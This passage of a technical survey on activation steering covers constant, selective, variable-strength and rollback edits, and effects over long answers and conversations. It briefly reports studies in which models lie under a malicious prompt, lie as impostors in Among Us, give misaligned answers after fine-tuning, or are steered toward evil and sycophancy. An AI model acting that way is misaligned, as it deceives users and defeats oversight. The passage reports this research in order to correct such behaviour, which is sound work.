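*Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* (StMP) uses the same condition but adds 2α(m − ρ) to the projection, which reflects it across the boundary when α = 1. The edit moves ρ to m + (2α − 1)(m − ρ), so it has no fixed target. With m = 0 and ρ = −2, a strength of 1 gives +2, and a strength of 4, which the researchers used for honesty, gives +14.

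A language model judge gave scores from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence (fluency, structure, grammar and relevance). Without an edit, Llama scored 93 for honesty with an honest system prompt and 24 with the malicious one. For compassion, the scores were 81 and 25. The table gives the scores with the malicious prompt and an edit, with coherence in brackets.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, prompt and answer edited | Honesty, answer only | Compassion, prompt and answer edited | Compassion, answer only |
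|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwFC | 75 (89) | 38 (91) | 78 (87) | 62 (93) |
| StTP | 77 (87) | 42 (89) | 75 (91) | 62 (94) |
| StMP | 62 (89) | 42 (91) | 71 (95) | 62 (94) |

The choice of which tokens to edit mattered more than the choice of edit. Editing the answer at every step closed only 20% to 26% of the honesty gap between the two system prompts, while editing the prompt as well closed 55% to 77%. Herbster and colleagues suggest that editing the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before generation begins. If only the answer is edited, every new token can still attend to the original instruction in the cache.

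None of the three edits scored highest in every test. On Qwen, with the prompt edited too, SwFC scored 80 for honesty, compared with 66 for StTP and 54 for StMP, but it had the lowest compassion score (71, compared with 77 and 78). The researchers chose layers and strengths by their measured scores, so all the results are probably somewhat optimistic. For honesty, the strengths they chose for StTP and StMP were the highest they tried, so stronger versions might have done better.

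The edits differed more clearly in how they failed. In the compassion test on Llama, SwFC lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The limit was 1,024 tokens, which suggests that many answers were cut off. StTP and StMP kept answers no longer than the aligned model's. But the strength chosen for SwFC in this test was 2, so the long answers came at twice that strength or more. SwFC didn't lengthen answers with honesty steering or on Qwen.

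On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the unedited Llama scored 82.2. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9 under StMP but only 65.8 under StTP, a loss of 16.4 points compared with about 13 for SwFC. On Llama, the states of neutral tokens fall near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treats ordinary exam questions as dishonest and corrects them. StTP's strength of 36 also set an extreme target, 36 standard deviations above the honest mean, although that standard deviation comes from whole-answer averages, which should vary less than single tokens.

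The preprint has not been replicated. It supports the limited claim that state-dependent edits can avoid some of the excess editing that a fixed coefficient produces, as long as the boundary suits the tokens it applies to.

### How constant editing makes text collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines these failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across seven behaviours. It distinguishes repetition collapse, where the output falls into a loop, from truncation collapse, where it ends too early. Collapse set in abruptly under certain conditions, and some behaviours were more vulnerable than others. The risk could also differ between steering the same behaviour up and steering it down, so steering strength alone doesn't predict when the text will break down.

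An edit applied at every step could make answers too long or too short by changing the chance that the model ends its answer. Suppose this chance, p, is the same at every step. The expected length is then 1/p tokens, so an average of 360 tokens corresponds to a chance of about 0.28%, and 1,000 tokens to 0.1%. Lowering the log-odds of the end marker by about 1 at every step would raise the average from 360 tokens to about 1,000, while raising them by 1 would cut it to about 133. Real answers don't end at a constant rate, and nobody has shown that this caused the long answers on Llama. But a steering vector can easily shift the log-odds of the end marker by accident, and reversing the vector would tend to reverse the shift.

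Loops also occur because language models tend to repeat words already in the text. If an edit makes a word more likely and the model generates it, both the edit and this tendency make the word more likely at the next step. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) gives the example "Since Since Since..." from constant steering. According to the paper, a constant edit is effective for persistent properties such as sentiment, but for multi-step reasoning it proposes a strength that decays with each generation step.

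Steered models can start inventing facts before they collapse into loops, and the invented facts are harder to notice. Braun and colleagues found this in a peer-reviewed study of steered summaries (*Findings of EACL 2026*). They steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, using difference-of-averages vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. The invented facts fitted the target and began to appear at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. For example, steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that weren't in the article. At still higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the vector.

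Text can describe an invented event fluently, so a coherence score like the one Herbster and colleagues used may miss it. In summarisation, comparing the output with the source can catch the invention before the text breaks down. Sentiment edits led to invention more often than readability edits, presumably because a summary can be made simpler without adding facts.

Toxicity was the hardest behaviour to induce without damaging the text. For Llama 8B, quality fell substantially at strengths above 1, but the summaries became toxic only at 2 or more, when they often just repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the edit could overcome only by pushing the hidden states far outside their normal range. A strength that is harmless for one behaviour and direction can therefore be damaging for another. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly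 damaged smaller ones.

The workshop paper's remedy is to steer only the early tokens, which reduced collapse and preserved the steering effect. Braun and colleagues instead combined a weaker vector with a written instruction. With Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 plus an instruction shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone. They also tried skipping tokens that already showed the concept, which reduced the damage but weakened control. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026), a study of models that describe images, gives a good reason to skip some tokens. It found that constant steering of a fixed response disturbed the likelihood of many background tokens unrelated to the errors the steering was meant to correct.

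### When continuous editing is the better choice

Continuous editing makes the most sense when something keeps moving the concept away from its intended value. In the worked example, the angry quotation moved the reading to −6 long after the start of the answer. An early edit could counteract the quotation only through the cache or the text already written, while a set-value edit at that token adds 9 directly.

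Bao and colleagues found that whole-sequence vectors were best at overriding a prompt instruction to avoid the concept, though they greatly reduced accuracy. The honesty results suggest that when the prompt works against the edit, the edit should cover the prompt as well as the answer.

Pressure against an edit can also come from the weights, which affect every token. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 40.7% of the time. Continuous edits with an honesty vector from the original model lowered this to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP. In the social deduction game *Among Us*, the rules reward lying in every round of discussion. Steering the two impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from about 49% to 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP. These results show that continuous edits can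 work under steady pressure, but a shorter edit might also have worked, since neither experiment tested a one-time edit.

Continuous editing added almost no time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which took 60.6 to 61.3 milliseconds to generate each token, depending on which of the three edits was applied, compared with 60.9 without an edit.

Repeated editing adds risk for little gain when the first few words of an answer determine its course, as in a refusal. For a trait that must persist in hostile context, a set-value edit with a threshold is a sensible starting point, provided that neutral text normally scores above the threshold. Running ordinary questions through the probe before applying the edit would have exposed the problem that lowered StTP's MMLU score by 16 points.

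## Editing only selected tokens during generation

An every-step edit also changes tokens that already fit the concept, where it risks damaging the text for little extra control. A selective edit skips some tokens. The rule that picks the rest can use a random draw, a probe's reading, the model's uncertainty about the next word, or a record of recent tokens. (It could also use grammar, such as editing just before a verb.)

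### A budget for edits

If one rule edits 20% of tokens and another edits 60%, it's hard to tell whether a better result comes from the choice of tokens or from their number. *Right Token, Right Time* therefore gives every rule the same budget p, the share of generated tokens that it may edit. With p = 0.3, a rule edits about 60 tokens in a 200-token answer. All rules add the same vector with the same strength at the same layer and differ only in the gate mₜ.

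The budget is an average share of tokens, so a single answer can go over or under it. For each rule, the researchers adjust one parameter, such as a threshold, until the rule edits a share p of the tokens on a separate set of examples, with the edits switched on. If edits work, the later text fits the concept better and fewer tokens fall below the threshold, so a threshold chosen on unedited text would edit too few tokens. On the evaluation prompts, every rule edited a share of tokens within 0.04 of its target.

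### Random draws and thresholds

The simplest rule is to edit each token independently with probability p. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues tested this in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026). On Llama 3.1 8B, editing a random half of the tokens reduced toxicity over 95% as much as editing all of them. Fear and sadness were harder to induce, and about 70% of the tokens had to be edited to keep over 75% of the full effect. On Gemma 2 2B, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as the share of edited tokens rose.

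Making one draw per text, which edits either the whole opening window of 32 or 64 tokens or nothing, had a weaker effect than drawing for each token at the same p. For fear on Llama at p = 0.5, drawing for each token gave roughly twice the gain of the 32-token window. But with one draw per text, p is the share of texts edited, and the window covers only the start of each one, so this method may have edited far fewer tokens in total.

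A threshold on the concept reading uses the budget where the text fits the concept least. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points towards the desired behaviour. The rule edits token t when

u·hₜ ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold. If five tokens have readings of 3, −1, 2, −4 and 0, a threshold of −1 edits the second and fourth, which uses a budget of 40%.

An uncertainty threshold applies the edit only when the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, −Σ P log P, exceeds a set value. Two words at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The idea is that a small edit is most likely to change the word when several words have similar probabilities. A variant edits when the entropy rises sharply from one token to the next.

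The model has its next-token probabilities only after its last layer, which is too late to edit a middle layer at the same position without a second pass. The uncertainty rules in the experiment therefore use the entropy from the previous step. If the model is undecided after "The desserts were" and picks "very", the rule edits the state at "very", which can affect the next word but not the choice of "very". The rules come from a method that also uses a trained scoring model and compares several samples, so their results don't show how well the full method works.

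### A controller that tracks recent tokens

A threshold treats a brief dip in the reading the same way as a long drift away from the concept. The controller in *Right Token, Right Time* adds a running average of recent shortfalls. It first puts the reading on a standard scale, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the calibration examples:

sₜ = (u·hₜ − μ) / σ

The shortfall is the distance from a chosen level s*, and the running average gives a weight β to the newest shortfall:

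eₜ = s* − sₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

The probability of editing the token is then

qₜ = q₀ + k₁eₜ + k₂ēₜ

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A random draw with this probability sets the gate. The researchers used s* = 0.75, k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, so the running average covers roughly the last five tokens. They tuned only the base value q₀ to match the budget.

The next table follows the controller over five tokens with made-up readings and q₀ = −0.5.

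| Token | Reading s | Shortfall e | Running average ē | Probability of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

At the first token the formula gives −0.5, which becomes 0. The next three tokens have the same reading, but the probability rises because the shortfall continues. If the shortfall continued indefinitely, the probability would approach 0.70. At the fifth token the text has partly recovered, and the probability drops to 0.10. Without the earlier shortfalls it would have been 0.02.

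The running average makes only a modest difference at these settings. A lasting shortfall of 1 eventually adds 1.2 to the probability, while a shortfall that alternates between 1 and −1 adds or subtracts about 1.02. Most of the change in probability comes from the current reading, which the threshold rule also uses.

The controller reads each state at the edit layer before editing it, so it responds to earlier edits only through the words they changed. (The paper also analyses the controller's stability, using a linear equation for how an edit changes the next reading.)

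### Results at equal budgets

The experiment used the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have no chat training. The researchers steered the models' continuations of toxic prompts away from toxicity, and their continuations of neutral prompts towards fear or sadness. They built each steering vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state using a small number of active features. For each target they took the ten features that differed most between 200 examples with the behaviour and 200 without it. Separate classifiers scored how far the continuations moved towards the target.

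In all six combinations of model and target, the concept threshold and the controller produced the largest shifts. At the smallest budgets, their shifts were two to three times those of the random and uncertainty rules, and the controller did best. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, because rules that edit nearly every token edit mostly the same ones. With about half the tokens edited, the controller kept 89% to 92% of the effect of full editing on the emotion targets.

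To measure how much steering harms answer quality, the researchers had Gemma answer 200 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark while steering it away from toxicity. Two language models judged whether each edited answer was better than the unedited one. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The selective rules in the table edited half the tokens.

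| Rule | Perplexity | Edited answer preferred, GPT-5 mini | Edited answer preferred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.0 | – | – |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Random draw | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| High uncertainty | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Rising uncertainty | 29.4 | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| Concept threshold | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Controller | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

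The controller barely reduced fluency, though both judges slightly preferred the answers from the simpler threshold. The choice of tokens mattered even more at a budget of 80%, where perplexity was 39.9 with randomly chosen tokens and 26.5 with the controller.

Inducing an emotion made the answers less helpful. With fear steering at half budget, the controller kept perplexity at 25.4, compared with 48.6 for full editing. However, the judges preferred its answers to the unedited ones only 44.6% and 46.2% of the time. Asking for fear in the prompt instead raised these rates to 50.3% and 48.1%.

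A separate test, also at half budget, removed parts of the controller. It used Gemma, the toxicity task and continuations of at most 64 tokens. Editing with a constant probability, which is equivalent to choosing tokens at random, lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. The running average alone lowered it by 0.15, the current shortfall alone by 0.21, and both together by 0.24. The last two results each varied by about 0.02 between runs, so adding the running average to the current shortfall plausibly helps, but only slightly.

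The random rule did much worse on Gemma than the July result on Llama might suggest. If editing a random half of the tokens gives 95% of the full effect, choosing tokens better can add little unless it has more effect than editing all of them. On Gemma, the controller had twice the effect of random selection at the same budget. So the possible benefit of a selection rule depends on the model and the target.

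The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the informed rules because the strength stayed fixed as the budget shrank, although Eshraghi and colleagues had found that the best strength rises when fewer tokens are edited. At a budget of 10%, a stronger random edit might close some of the gap, but more strength could also help the informed rules.

Second, the same number of edits can produce different amounts of steering. After each edit, the software limits the state's component along the steering vector to between 0 and 40. On Gemma, the toxicity edit subtracts 35 from this component, but the lower limit stops it at 0. A token at 30 therefore moves by 30, while a token at 10 moves by only 10. The upper limit has a similar effect on the emotion edits. The informed rules pick the tokens furthest from the target, where the edit can move the state most. This could explain part of the larger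 shift, but not the better fluency.

Both papers are unreplicated preprints with largely the same authors, and they tested only small base models writing short English texts.

### Varying the strength

A budget is useful for comparing rules but is an odd goal in practice. A harmless answer may need no edits, while an answer in a hostile conversation may need them throughout. A method can instead adjust the edit's strength at each token, letting it fall to almost nothing where no correction is needed.

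An early reason to edit only selected tokens came from *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, in which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) compared schedules for applying edits. They steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal writing. When they edited only the first step, the model almost never kept to the new language. In one example, the question asked for two types of desert biomes and the target language was Italian. The model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate".

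Editing every step kept the answer in Italian, but at four times the strength the answer became nonsense made of Italian words. Reducing the strength linearly to zero kept most of the control and improved fluency. The best settings still differed by property, which led to a method that sets the strength at each step from the model's own predictions.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a probe's probability to set the strength. For each layer, they train a logistic regression to separate 32 unwanted texts, such as toxic sentences, from 32 neutral ones. At each token it gives a probability g that the state belongs to the unwanted kind. The method then mixes the original state with the edited one:

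h′ = (1 − g) h + g T(h)

where T is any existing edit. For an additive edit, T(h) = h + λv, so the formula reduces to h′ = h + gλv. With λ = 2, a token that looks toxic (g = 0.9) gets a strength of 1.8, and a neutral one (g = 0.05) gets 0.1.

They combined this with several kinds of edit. For each version, they chose the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%, then compared the versions at those strengths. These are the toxicity scores for a difference-of-averages vector.

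| Model | No edit | Constant strength | Strength scaled by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Scaling preserves unrelated text, but it doesn't improve the edit where the edit applies. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. For a story about an old man in a forest, the constant edit produced programming code, while the scaled edit continued the story sensibly even at double the overall strength. For a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the scaled edit removed the bananas but produced a garbled passage about text files.

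The strength can also come from imitating a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte, who had found that written instructions shift some tokens strongly and others barely, train a small function to reproduce this pattern:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly the edit acts on each state h. The maximum switches the edit off wherever w·h + b is negative. Training fits w, b and z together so that the edited states come close to those the model produces for the same text with the instruction in the prompt.

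Heyman and Vandeputte compared constant and variable edit strength on three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts), and scored how strongly the answers showed each trait at a fixed level of coherence. With edits at one layer, variable strength raised the average score from 79.3 to 91.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, from 89.0 to 98.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 71.6 to 83.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. With edits at every layer, constant and variable strength differed by less than one point on each model. They suggest that the model itself moves the effect of constant edits to suitable tokens in later layers.

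Variable strength helped much more with instructions about format. With single-layer edits, four models followed 11% to 19% of these instructions at constant strength and 55% to 66% at variable strength. However, the overall strength was set to 1 in both cases without tuning, which may have put the constant edit at a disadvantage. A written instruction still worked better on three of the four models. Some instructions also contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector for "sections" can't supply.

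The two methods differ in where they apply the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues edit most where the unwanted concept appears, which makes sense for removing toxicity. Heyman and Vandeputte edit where an instruction would have had an effect. This may work better for adding a trait, because the best place to add humour isn't necessarily the least humorous word. Neither paper tests the other's rule.

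### Going back to rewrite a few tokens

Any rule that chooses when to edit based on the generated text can apply the edit too late. In "The desserts were very bland", the sentiment may become clear only at "bland", and an edit there can't change a word that has already been generated.

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that deletes recent tokens and regenerates them with the edit applied. After each generated token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability that the answer has drifted from the desired behaviour. If the average exceeds a threshold, the method removes the last ten tokens and generates again from that point. It edits the replacement tokens and everything after them, with a strength proportional to the estimated probability. The method therefore chooses when to start editing, but doesn't decide separately whether to edit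 each later token.

The experiments tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA. The open-ended score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by refusing to answer. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions for which the model ranks the correct answer first.

| Version | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.5 | 33.4 |
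| Edit every answer at fixed strength | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |
| Detect drift, but keep the text | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Detect drift and go back, fixed strength | 82.1 | 43.0 |
| Detect drift and go back, strength scaled to drift | 80.6 | 48.7 |

Without going back, the edited answers scored worse than unedited ones on the open-ended task. An edit made after a false claim may disturb the rest of the answer without removing the claim. Going back raised the open-ended score by more than 18 points. Scaling the strength to the drift helped on multiple choice but slightly lowered the open-ended score, so the evidence for it is weaker than for going back.

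The method performed similarly at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5, but its open-ended score fell sharply at 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suggest that excessive editing caused the drop. But under their rule, a higher threshold triggers fewer edits, so missed errors seem a more likely cause.

Going back adds about ten tokens of computation each time, or about 5% for one correction in a 200-token answer. The software has to delete the removed tokens' keys and values from the cache, since otherwise the model could still attend to them while generating the new text. A chatbot that displays words as it generates them would have to delay its output by ten tokens or delete text the user has already seen.

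### What a selection rule costs and how it fails

The computation is otherwise negligible. Checking a concept threshold takes one dot product per token, about a millionth of the computation in a forward pass, and the controller adds a few operations on single numbers. Methods that scale the strength at every layer need a dot product per layer. Most of the effort comes before generation, in collecting labelled examples, training the probe and recalibrating the threshold for each new model or concept.

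An uninformative probe does limited harm. If its readings are noise, a threshold with a fixed budget selects tokens at random. In dynamically scaled steering, a probe that can't separate the two kinds of text gives probabilities near 0.5, so every token gets about half the usual strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this fallback to ordinary steering an advantage.

A probe that is confidently wrong is worse. If a toxicity probe has mostly learned to recognise swear words, it will miss a polite threat and trigger edits on a harmless quotation that contains them. Herbster and colleagues' edit made this kind of mistake when it treated neutral exam questions as dishonest. The threshold and the controller have a further weakness because they use the same vector to detect the concept and to edit it. If the vector misses one form of toxicity, the rule won't detect it, and the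 edit would do little about it even if triggered.

When a method edits several layers, the lower edits can also mislead probes in higher layers, because those probes read states that have already been changed. Suppose an edit at layer 10 causes the probe at layer 20 to classify the state as harmless, while the model is still likely to write an insult. The probe then weakens the edit at layer 20 when it is still needed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a version of their probes on already edited states. It did about as well as the original overall, and they conclude that the problem has little practical effect. Their evidence comes from average toxicity scores, which could hide failures on particular prompts.

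Reading the state before a single-layer edit avoids this problem within a forward pass, but the edited text can still cause the probe to make errors. In one fear example from *Right Token, Right Time*, the controller's continuation begins "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear'". A probe might classify this as fearful because it contains the word, and switch the edit off before the text expresses any fear. An emotion classifier could make the same mistake when scoring the result.

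## How the effect changes over long answers and conversations

Over a long text, the effect of a single edit can fade, and the effects of repeated edits can build up. Conversations complicate both because the user's new messages come between the edited replies.

### A simple equation for carry-over

*Right Token, Right Time* describes the change from one token to the next with a linear equation. Let s(t) be the concept reading at token t, before any edit to that token and in standard deviations. Apart from random noise,

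s(t+1) = φ·s(t) + (1 − φ)·β₀ + g·m(t)

Here m(t) is the gate, β₀ is the level at which the reading settles without edits, and g is how much one edit shifts the next token's reading. The carry-over φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ is 0.9, 90% of the reading's distance from β₀ carries over to the next token.

Suppose φ is 0.9 and g is 0.2 (made-up values). A single edit raises the next token's reading by 0.2, the one after that by 0.18, and the tenth by 0.2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.08. The effect halves every 6.6 tokens, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 is about 6.6. Under constant editing, the shift loses a tenth of its size and gains 0.2 at each new token, so it levels off at g / (1 − φ) = 2.0, where the loss equals the gain.

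| Shift in the reading at token | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One edit every 25 tokens | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| An edit at every token | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 1.99 |

Edits 25 tokens apart hardly overlap, so the hundredth has about the same effect as the first. But this result depends heavily on φ. If φ is 0.99, the half-life is 69 tokens, and the shift from constant editing levels off at 20, reaching 90% of that after about 230 tokens. With that φ, the paper's toxicity and emotion tests, which stop at 128 tokens, would end while the shift was still growing.

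A single-layer edit changes later readings at its own layer only by changing words, so the equation covers only the effects that pass through the text. The push g is therefore an average over many runs. If an edit changes the next word in one run out of ten, and the new word raises the reading by 2, then g is 0.2, even though the shift in each run is either 0 or 2.

The equation is also an assumption, which *Right Token, Right Time* uses as an approximation to prove that its controller is stable. The paper makes this assumption only where the controller edits some tokens and skips others, so applying the equation to an edit at every token goes beyond the paper.

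The effect of an early edit can last much longer than the equation predicts if the edit determines the opening words. An edit that makes the model begin with "Sorry", for example, changes β₀, the level towards which all later readings move. In Zhu and Zhu's formatting tests, brief edits at the start still affected the last line of answers that could run to 4,096 tokens. For an effect to have a half-life of even 1,000 tokens, φ would have to be 0.9993. An early edit can also have a very short effect. Scalena and colleagues' one-step edit towards Italian affected only the first word.

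### Repeated edits at paragraph breaks

If each edit gives the same push, widely spaced edits should work as well late in an answer as early on. Vitenko tested this on 120 mathematics questions, 111 of them from GSM8K, using the edit that makes Qwen3-1.7B check its reasoning less often. Each answer could be up to 6,144 tokens long. Vitenko added the vector at every paragraph break and counted the paragraphs that open with an English expression of doubt, such as "Wait". A control run added a random vector of the same length at the same places.

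| Paragraph | No edit | Edited | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The edit removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position, while the random vector had little effect. The edits also didn't seem to build up damage, since repetition fell over the course of the edited answers and paragraphs stayed about as long as before. This fits Vitenko's replay, in which cached edits barely changed later tokens.

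In this table, the effect of a fresh edit stays constant. The table doesn't show how long a single edit lasts, because almost every paragraph in it begins directly after an edited break. The bottom rows may also come from less typical answers, since the edit shortens the reasoning and many edited answers probably end before the 31st paragraph.

Edits that start late shorten answers nearly as much as edits that start early. On 200 other questions, the unedited model wrote 3,856 tokens on average. Editing from the first paragraph break reduced this by 48.6%. Waiting for 256 tokens reduced it by 51.5%, and waiting for 512 reduced it by 46.9%. Waiting for 1,024 tokens, more than a quarter of the average unedited answer, still reduced it by 44.2%.

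In another test, the model reasoned without edits until it gave the same trial answer four times in a row. Vitenko then had it continue from that text with and without the edit. The edit cut the remaining reasoning by 75%, with an estimated accuracy change of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7). A long unedited stretch evidently doesn't stop later edits from working, at least when each one acts on the start of a new paragraph.

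### Which tokens count as generated in a conversation

A rule that edits every generated token becomes ambiguous at the second turn, when the first reply is already part of the prompt. If the software keeps its cache between turns, the edited keys and values of every earlier reply remain available. If it reprocesses the whole transcript and edits only new tokens, it recomputes those keys and values without the edits, so earlier edits affect later replies only through the words they produced.

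The same steering vector could therefore behave differently in two chat programs. Keeping the cache preserves more of the edit, along with any damage. Vitenko cites *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang and colleagues, 2026), which found that editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

### Twenty turns with an edit on every reply

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and kept the cache throughout. They tested each method in 30 conversations, six for each of five AxBench concepts, which included islands, mathematical operations and the textures of materials. Each reply could have up to 300 tokens. After the first question, the user's messages followed a fixed script of follow-ups that referred back to earlier replies without naming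 a subject.

The comparison included contrastive activation addition and representation engineering, which adds a direction that captures the main variation between examples with and without the concept. Linear-AcT instead fits a linear map from a state's usual values to those typical of the concept and applies it at several layers. The system prompt contained one instruction, at the start, to focus on the concept in all replies.

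Xenos and colleagues' own method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to remove unrelated features from the steering vector. It starts from the difference between the target concept's average state and the mean of the averages for all concepts. That difference may include a topic or writing style that happened to be common in the examples. To filter these out, the method computes

A = S_target − r·S_others

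where S measures how far a concept's examples spread from the common mean, S_others is the average spread of the other concepts, and r sets how strongly to penalise it. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions in which the target varies much more than the other concepts do. The method keeps only the part of the difference that lies along these directions.

A language model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies with a rating of at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

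| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Representation engineering | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| No edit | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

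Contrastive covariance steering ended with the highest joint score, but its lead over the system prompt is uncertain. Each percentage is based on at most 90 replies, so a gap of nine points is about eight replies. The replies come from 30 conversations on five concepts, and replies within a conversation are not independent. The drop for contrastive activation addition is much too large for the small sample to explain.

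Filtering out unrelated features might help more in a conversation than in a single reply, because an unwanted component enters every new token and stays in the cache, but the conversation test doesn't isolate this cause. In a separate test with single replies, Xenos and colleagues built vectors from examples, about 90% of which shared one topic. This lowered the steering score by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it.

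The researchers tuned every steering method on the first turn. A strength that gives the best single reply may be too high for twenty replies, and a weaker vector might have kept replies fluent for longer under contrastive activation addition. After the first turn, the judge also stopped rating whether replies addressed the user's message, so a fluent reply about islands counted as a success even if the user had asked about something else. The study is an unreplicated preprint, and the researchers were testing their own method.

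### Changing the style halfway through

A conversation may also require a different concept partway through. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding entries to the cache instead of editing hidden states. The method runs a description of the wanted style through the model, turns its hidden states into keys and values, and adds these as extra slots at a few selected layers. New tokens can attend to the slots, but the description never appears in the conversation.

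The stored keys don't encode a position in the text, so the thousandth token can access the slots as easily as the first. A written instruction at the start, by contrast, gets further away with each turn. The researchers can also replace the slots without rewriting the transcript.

The test had 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns. Partway through, the user asked for a change of style, such as from warm to assertive (at turn 13 in the 24-turn conversations). GPT-4o-mini scored only the replies after the change. The shift score is the new style's score minus the old style's, and a separate score measures reply quality.

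| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, all lengths | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 24 turns | Llama-3.1-8B, all lengths | Llama-3.1-8B, 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift score, prompt fixed at the start | 0.438 | 0.344 | 1.178 | 0.964 |
| Shift score, contrastive activation addition | 0.526 | 0.497 | 1.554 | 1.380 |
| Shift score, Memory Inception | 0.816 | 0.651 | 1.516 | 1.344 |
| Quality, prompt fixed at the start | 8.54 | 8.54 | 7.58 | 7.76 |
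| Quality, contrastive activation addition | 8.44 | 8.37 | 7.34 | 7.43 |
| Quality, Memory Inception | 7.75 | 7.80 | 7.00 | 7.03 |

Memory Inception shifted Qwen's style the most, but contrastive activation addition did slightly better on Llama. Memory Inception had the lowest quality scores on both models. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the prompt from the start of the conversation stayed in place after the user had asked for a new style, while Memory Inception could update its guidance. A prompt rewritten at the same turn would be a fairer comparison, but Liu and colleagues treat it only as a separate check because it takes up more of the cache.

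All three methods scored lower on the 24-turn conversations than overall. Each score averages all the replies after the change, so the lower scores could mean that the new style weakened from turn 13 to turn 24 or that it was weaker from the beginning. The longer conversations also contain later complications and changed priorities, which could make a style harder to adopt at any turn.

Liu and colleagues ran a second test of how well the target style persisted against opposing text. They filled the context with replies in the opposite style, then started the conversation and set the target style once. Every method weakened on Qwen as the opposing text grew longer. Memory Inception lost the least on average, and the written prompt did especially badly on the two hardest styles, dismissive and anxious. These results, too, come from an unreplicated preprint.

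### An adapter that edits every token

*DIAL* (2026) aims for steadier control by using a small trained network to edit the hidden state h at every token of the prompt and the answer. The network takes a written instruction, such as to write like Shakespeare, and a number for how strongly to follow it. At each token, it outputs a direction u and a threshold τ. If u·h is below τ, the edit moves h along u just far enough to reach the threshold, and a further step may adjust the length of h. This is a set-value edit whose direction and target can change from token to token.

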